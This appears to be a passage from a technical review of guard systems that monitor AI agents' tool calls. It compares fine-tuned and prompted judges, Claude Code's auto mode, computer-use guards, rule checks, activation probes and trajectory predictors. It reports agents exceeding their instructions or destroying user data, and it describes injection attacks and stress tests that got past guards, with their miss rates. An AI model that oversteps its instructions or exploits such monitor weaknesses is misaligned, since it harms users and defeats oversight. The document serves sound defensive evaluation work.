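The comparison by Zheng and colleagues is a harder test for fine-tuning, because it includes newer general models and test sets from several groups. The table gives average accuracy. The second column leaves out ATBench because StepGuard's training data closely follow that benchmark's tools and risk categories.

| Judge | Finished trajectories, three sets | Without ATBench | Single calls, two sets |
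|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 83.0% | 91.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 82.1% | 91.4% | 82.9% |
| StepGuard, 4 billion, fine-tuned | 83.0% | 88.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 70.5% | 77.3% | 79.3% |

Fine-tuning raised StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, to about the level of models many times its size, but not clearly beyond them. On finished trajectories, it ties with GPT-5.4 only because of ATBench, where it leads by 5.3 points. Without ATBench, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B are both ahead. On single calls, StepGuard has the highest accuracy, but Qwen3.5-397B has a slightly higher F1 (84.4% against 84.1%).

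The choice of prompt could determine whether GPT-5.4 or StepGuard scores higher. Using the higher ATBench score from the benchmark's own paper would raise GPT-5.4's average on the three trajectory sets to 85.6%, 2.6 points above StepGuard's.

GPT-5.4 and StepGuard make different mistakes. The approximate rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores and the number of cases of each kind.

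| Test set | Unsafe cases flagged, GPT-5.4 / StepGuard | Safe cases flagged, GPT-5.4 / StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench, finished trajectories | 79% / 72% | 47% / 29% |
| AgentDojo, single calls | 98% / 99% | 8% / 6% |
| AgentHarm, single calls | 100% / 79% | 63% / 31% |

On AgentHarm, GPT-5.4 caught practically every unsafe call but also flagged almost two-thirds of the safe ones. GPT-5 showed the same pattern more strongly on Pre-Exec Bench. StepGuard flagged half as many safe calls as GPT-5.4 but missed a fifth of the unsafe ones. It might therefore suit a company whose agents do legitimate security work, while one that fears deliberate misuse might prefer GPT-5.4. Llama Guard 3, a chat moderation model, was more accurate than either on AgentHarm, at 82.2%, because the harm is often visible in the request.

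GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so these scores may understate what a prompted judge can do at the end of 2026. Fine-tuned guards would benefit from newer models too, though perhaps not as quickly, because those models could write better training data. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations that StepGuard was trained to reproduce.

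### Cost, speed and control

If accuracy is about equal, the main reasons to fine-tune are practical. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, about four times as many as StepGuard, but a server has to hold all 397 billion in memory. At two bytes per parameter, that takes about 800 gigabytes, compared with 8 for StepGuard. A company can run StepGuard on one ordinary graphics card, next to the agent, without sending its customers' files to an outside provider. The company also decides when the guard changes, whereas a provider may retire or update a hosted model.

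Large open-weight models offer the same control to a company that can afford the hardware. A prompted judge can also cost less to run than its size suggests if fixed rules handle routine calls without it and the server reuses its computation for the unchanged part of the prompt.

Prompted models have the advantage when policies change often. Suppose a company decides that its agents may share files with a new accounting firm. With a prompted model, someone adds the firm's domain to a list. With a fine-tuned guard, the developers may need new training examples and another round of tests, unless they trained it to follow a policy given as input.

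A small fine-tuned guard can still outperform a prompted general model on a narrow task that general models do badly. ObligationGuard, for example, found more of the tasks that coding agents had left undone than any of the much larger models tested.

### The guard in Claude Code

The best-documented guard in a widely used product is a prompted general model. Anthropic writes that its auto mode uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that is fixed except for three parts customers can edit: which systems to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The default list has more than twenty blocking rules, such as not sending internal data to outside services.

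The guard receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own text, so that it can't justify a bad action to the guard, and removes tool outputs, because they can contain injections. In the folder example, the guard's input would include the request to tidy the folder and the e-mail that sends the files to a stranger. It wouldn't include the contents of notes.txt, but the e-mail plainly doesn't fit the request.

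This design keeps injections from reaching the guard, which prevents the shortcut that made several other guards block harmless calls after an injection. It also leaves the guard with less evidence. For example, if the agent deletes a job called abc123, the guard can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or guessed it. When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool outputs, the guard became worse at catching an agent that exceeded its instructions. Given only the tool calls, the guard missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

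The published miss rates vary with the test:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% |
| 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |

The last figure comes from the most realistic cases, but there are only 52, so its margin of error is about 10 points. A developer can improve a prompted guard without changing its weights. In the test Anthropic reported in August 2026, Apollo, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the guard. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the guard more facts, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the updated guard caught about half of those that the earlier version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those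 that the earlier version had caught.

Harder boundary cases can produce far worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test in which permitted and forbidden targets were made easy to confuse. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). Some of the misses never reached the guard, because auto mode allows file edits inside a project without a check, but it also missed 70% of the unsafe actions that qualified for a check. This is a second-hand account of a test designed to find failures, so 81% is a poor estimate of the miss rate in normal use. The results suggest that judging exactly what the user permitted is much harder than spotting a dangerous command.

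Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose Auto-review mode checks actions in a similar way. Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts, 10 in each of 72 scenarios. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode and never with it, so Claude's guard had almost nothing to prevent in this test. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

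### Prompted guards for computer use

Agents that click and type on a screen are harder to check, because the same click can be safe or harmful depending on what is open. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested prompted models on 324 such actions. Each model received the user's instruction, a screenshot, a structured description of the screen and the proposed action, then classified the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. People had labelled every action from the same information.

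Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 79.9% of the time, GPT-5.1 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.2%. Gemini may have had an advantage because it had proposed 217 of the 324 actions. On the 58 actions from tasks with a hidden hazard, Gemini was right only half the time.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then ran an agent on 45 of these hazardous tasks, with and without Gemini as a guard. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser history also contains other sites. Deleting everything completes the task but also destroys records the user wanted to keep.

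| Outcome | No guard | Gemini guard |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Task completed with harm | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | 0 | 2 |

The guard turned one harmful run into a safe one, stopped another harmful run, and stopped one run that would have been safe. It was 80% accurate on single actions but had almost no effect on whole tasks, probably because the accuracy figure averages over many easy actions, while the harm depends on a few hard ones.

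The study also shows that prompted guards, like trained ones, can fail to transfer. DeAction, a prompted guard, had reached 84% accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its developers' benchmark. With the same model, it scored 58% on OSGuard and caught only 21% of the unsafe actions. The study did not include a fine-tuned guard, which might do better or worse on these tasks.

### Rules on tool calls

Fixed rules are the simplest alternative to a model. A rule might block any e-mail to an address outside the company, which would stop the theft in the folder example with almost no computation. The rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement, so an attacker can't get around it with persuasive text. But it would also block e-mails to customers, and a rule loose enough to allow those may also allow harmful ones.

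Users of Claude Code often write rules that are too loose. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows any action. Auto mode ignores rules that broad and sends the commands to its guard.

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check each proposed tool call for wrong arguments, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. The paper describes these checks as rule-based, though a language model applies them. If a call failed a check, the agent received the reason and could try again up to twice. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios (19.9%) into successes and caused 2 of 429 successful ones (0.5%) to fail.

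Adding safety instructions to the agent's own prompt helped less than the checks did. The instructions changed the scores of six agents by −0.3 to +5.5 points, while the checks raised them by 2.8 to 7.7. The instructions made almost no difference for the strongest agents, perhaps because those agents already followed most of the advice.

These numbers are weak evidence about preventing harm, because most scenarios test whether an agent completes office tasks with the right calls, such as checking a calendar for conflicts before adding a meeting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results, so the checks could have scored higher by sharing the grader's biases. Still, the low false-positive rate is encouraging for the approach of asking a model several narrow questions about a call instead of one broad question about its safety.

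### Reading a model's internal states

A detector can also use a language model without fine-tuning it or asking it for a verdict. As the model processes a record, it produces a vector of numbers at each layer. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, trained small classifiers on these vectors and called the method TACIT. The simplest version computes

probability of unsafe = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

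where *x* is the vector from one layer, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For Qwen3-4B this has 5,121 trainable parameters. The model can be any open-weight model that reads the log, so the method also works when the agent's own internals are inaccessible.

Jiao and Anderson found that guards can hold information that their verdicts do not reflect. They used pairs of trajectories that were identical except for the description of the called tool. In each pair, one trajectory was unsafe because its tool description lacked information that the other's included. The output scores of three guards ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a direction in the same guards' internal vectors ranked up to 94% of them correctly. When they instead changed the description of a tool that the agent never called, this signal disappeared,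 as it should.

The next table gives macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe records) across six sets of finished trajectories. AgentDoG is the released 4-billion-parameter guard, and the other detectors use Qwen3-4B.

| Detector | After training on other records from the same six sets | On each set, after training on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, without further training | 62.3 | 61.1 |
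| TACIT, one layer | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Full fine-tuning on the same data | 84.2 | Not reported |

In the first column, reading internal states matched full fine-tuning on the same data, and the one-layer version trained in about 22 minutes instead of more than two hours. This is good evidence that a developer with labelled records doesn't have to fine-tune the language model itself.

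Most of the advantage disappears on unfamiliar test sets. On ATBench, the several-layer version scored 94.5 after training on other ATBench records and 58.7 without them. Training examples from the right environment mattered more than the choice of method, although some of the gain probably comes from shortcuts common to records in the same benchmark. The method still needs labelled data, so it depends on the quality of the synthetic examples.

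TACIT takes about 40 milliseconds per record, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard, because it generates no text. For the same reason, it can't give the agent or a reviewer an explanation. Jiao and Anderson did not compare TACIT with a large general model, and they tested it on finished records instead of calls that were about to run.

### Predicting where a series of calls leads

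Some harm builds up over several steps. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and then create a public link. Each action is routine, but together they expose the file. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built a small predictor for such cases. It uses Qwen3-4B only to convert text into vectors and works as follows:

1. A small network keeps a fixed-size summary of everything that has happened so far and updates it at each step.
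2. When the agent proposes a call, the network predicts what the summary will look like afterwards.
3. One classifier estimates from this prediction whether the call itself is harmful. Another estimates whether the agent is heading towards harm.
4. The guard combines the current estimates with those from recent steps, and allows the call, holds it or blocks it.

The second classifier learns from labels that decrease with distance from the first harmful action. A step *d* steps before that action gets the target exp(−(*d* − 1)/ρ), up to a fixed distance. If ρ were 2, the last three steps before the harm would have targets of 0.37, 0.61 and 1. The combined score is close to 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃), where each *p* is one estimate of risk, so several low estimates can produce a higher score. For example, estimates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of 0.66.

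DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per call. Two guards that reason with a language model, GuardAgent and SafePred, took between 5 and 19 seconds in the same tests. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on one dataset, SafetyDrift, and used the same thresholds everywhere else.

| Test set | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, unseen part | 96.3% | 3.7% |
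| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |

The SafetyDrift result looks excellent but rests on very few cases. The published percentages fit a test with 27 safe trajectories, so the 3.7% false-alarm rate would be a single false alarm. On this set, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the harm. That early warning is valuable if the guard predicted the harm, but the scoring credits any interruption in a trajectory that later turns harmful, even if the guard stopped a harmless step for a bad reason.

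On AgentDojo, DreamGuard flagged almost a third of safe trajectories. AgentDoG 1.5, a fine-tuned language model, caught 76.6% of unsafe trajectories, nearly as many as DreamGuard, and flagged fewer safe ones (19.6%). DreamGuard's thresholds limit false alarms only when new trajectories resemble the safe ones that Lin and colleagues used to set the thresholds, and AgentDojo's apparently do not.

A company could reset the threshold using only its own harmless records. With 100 safe trajectories and a target of 5% false alarms, it would take the highest score from each trajectory, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 96th. On tasks like AgentDojo's, this would raise the threshold, so the guard would catch fewer than 77% of the unsafe trajectories.
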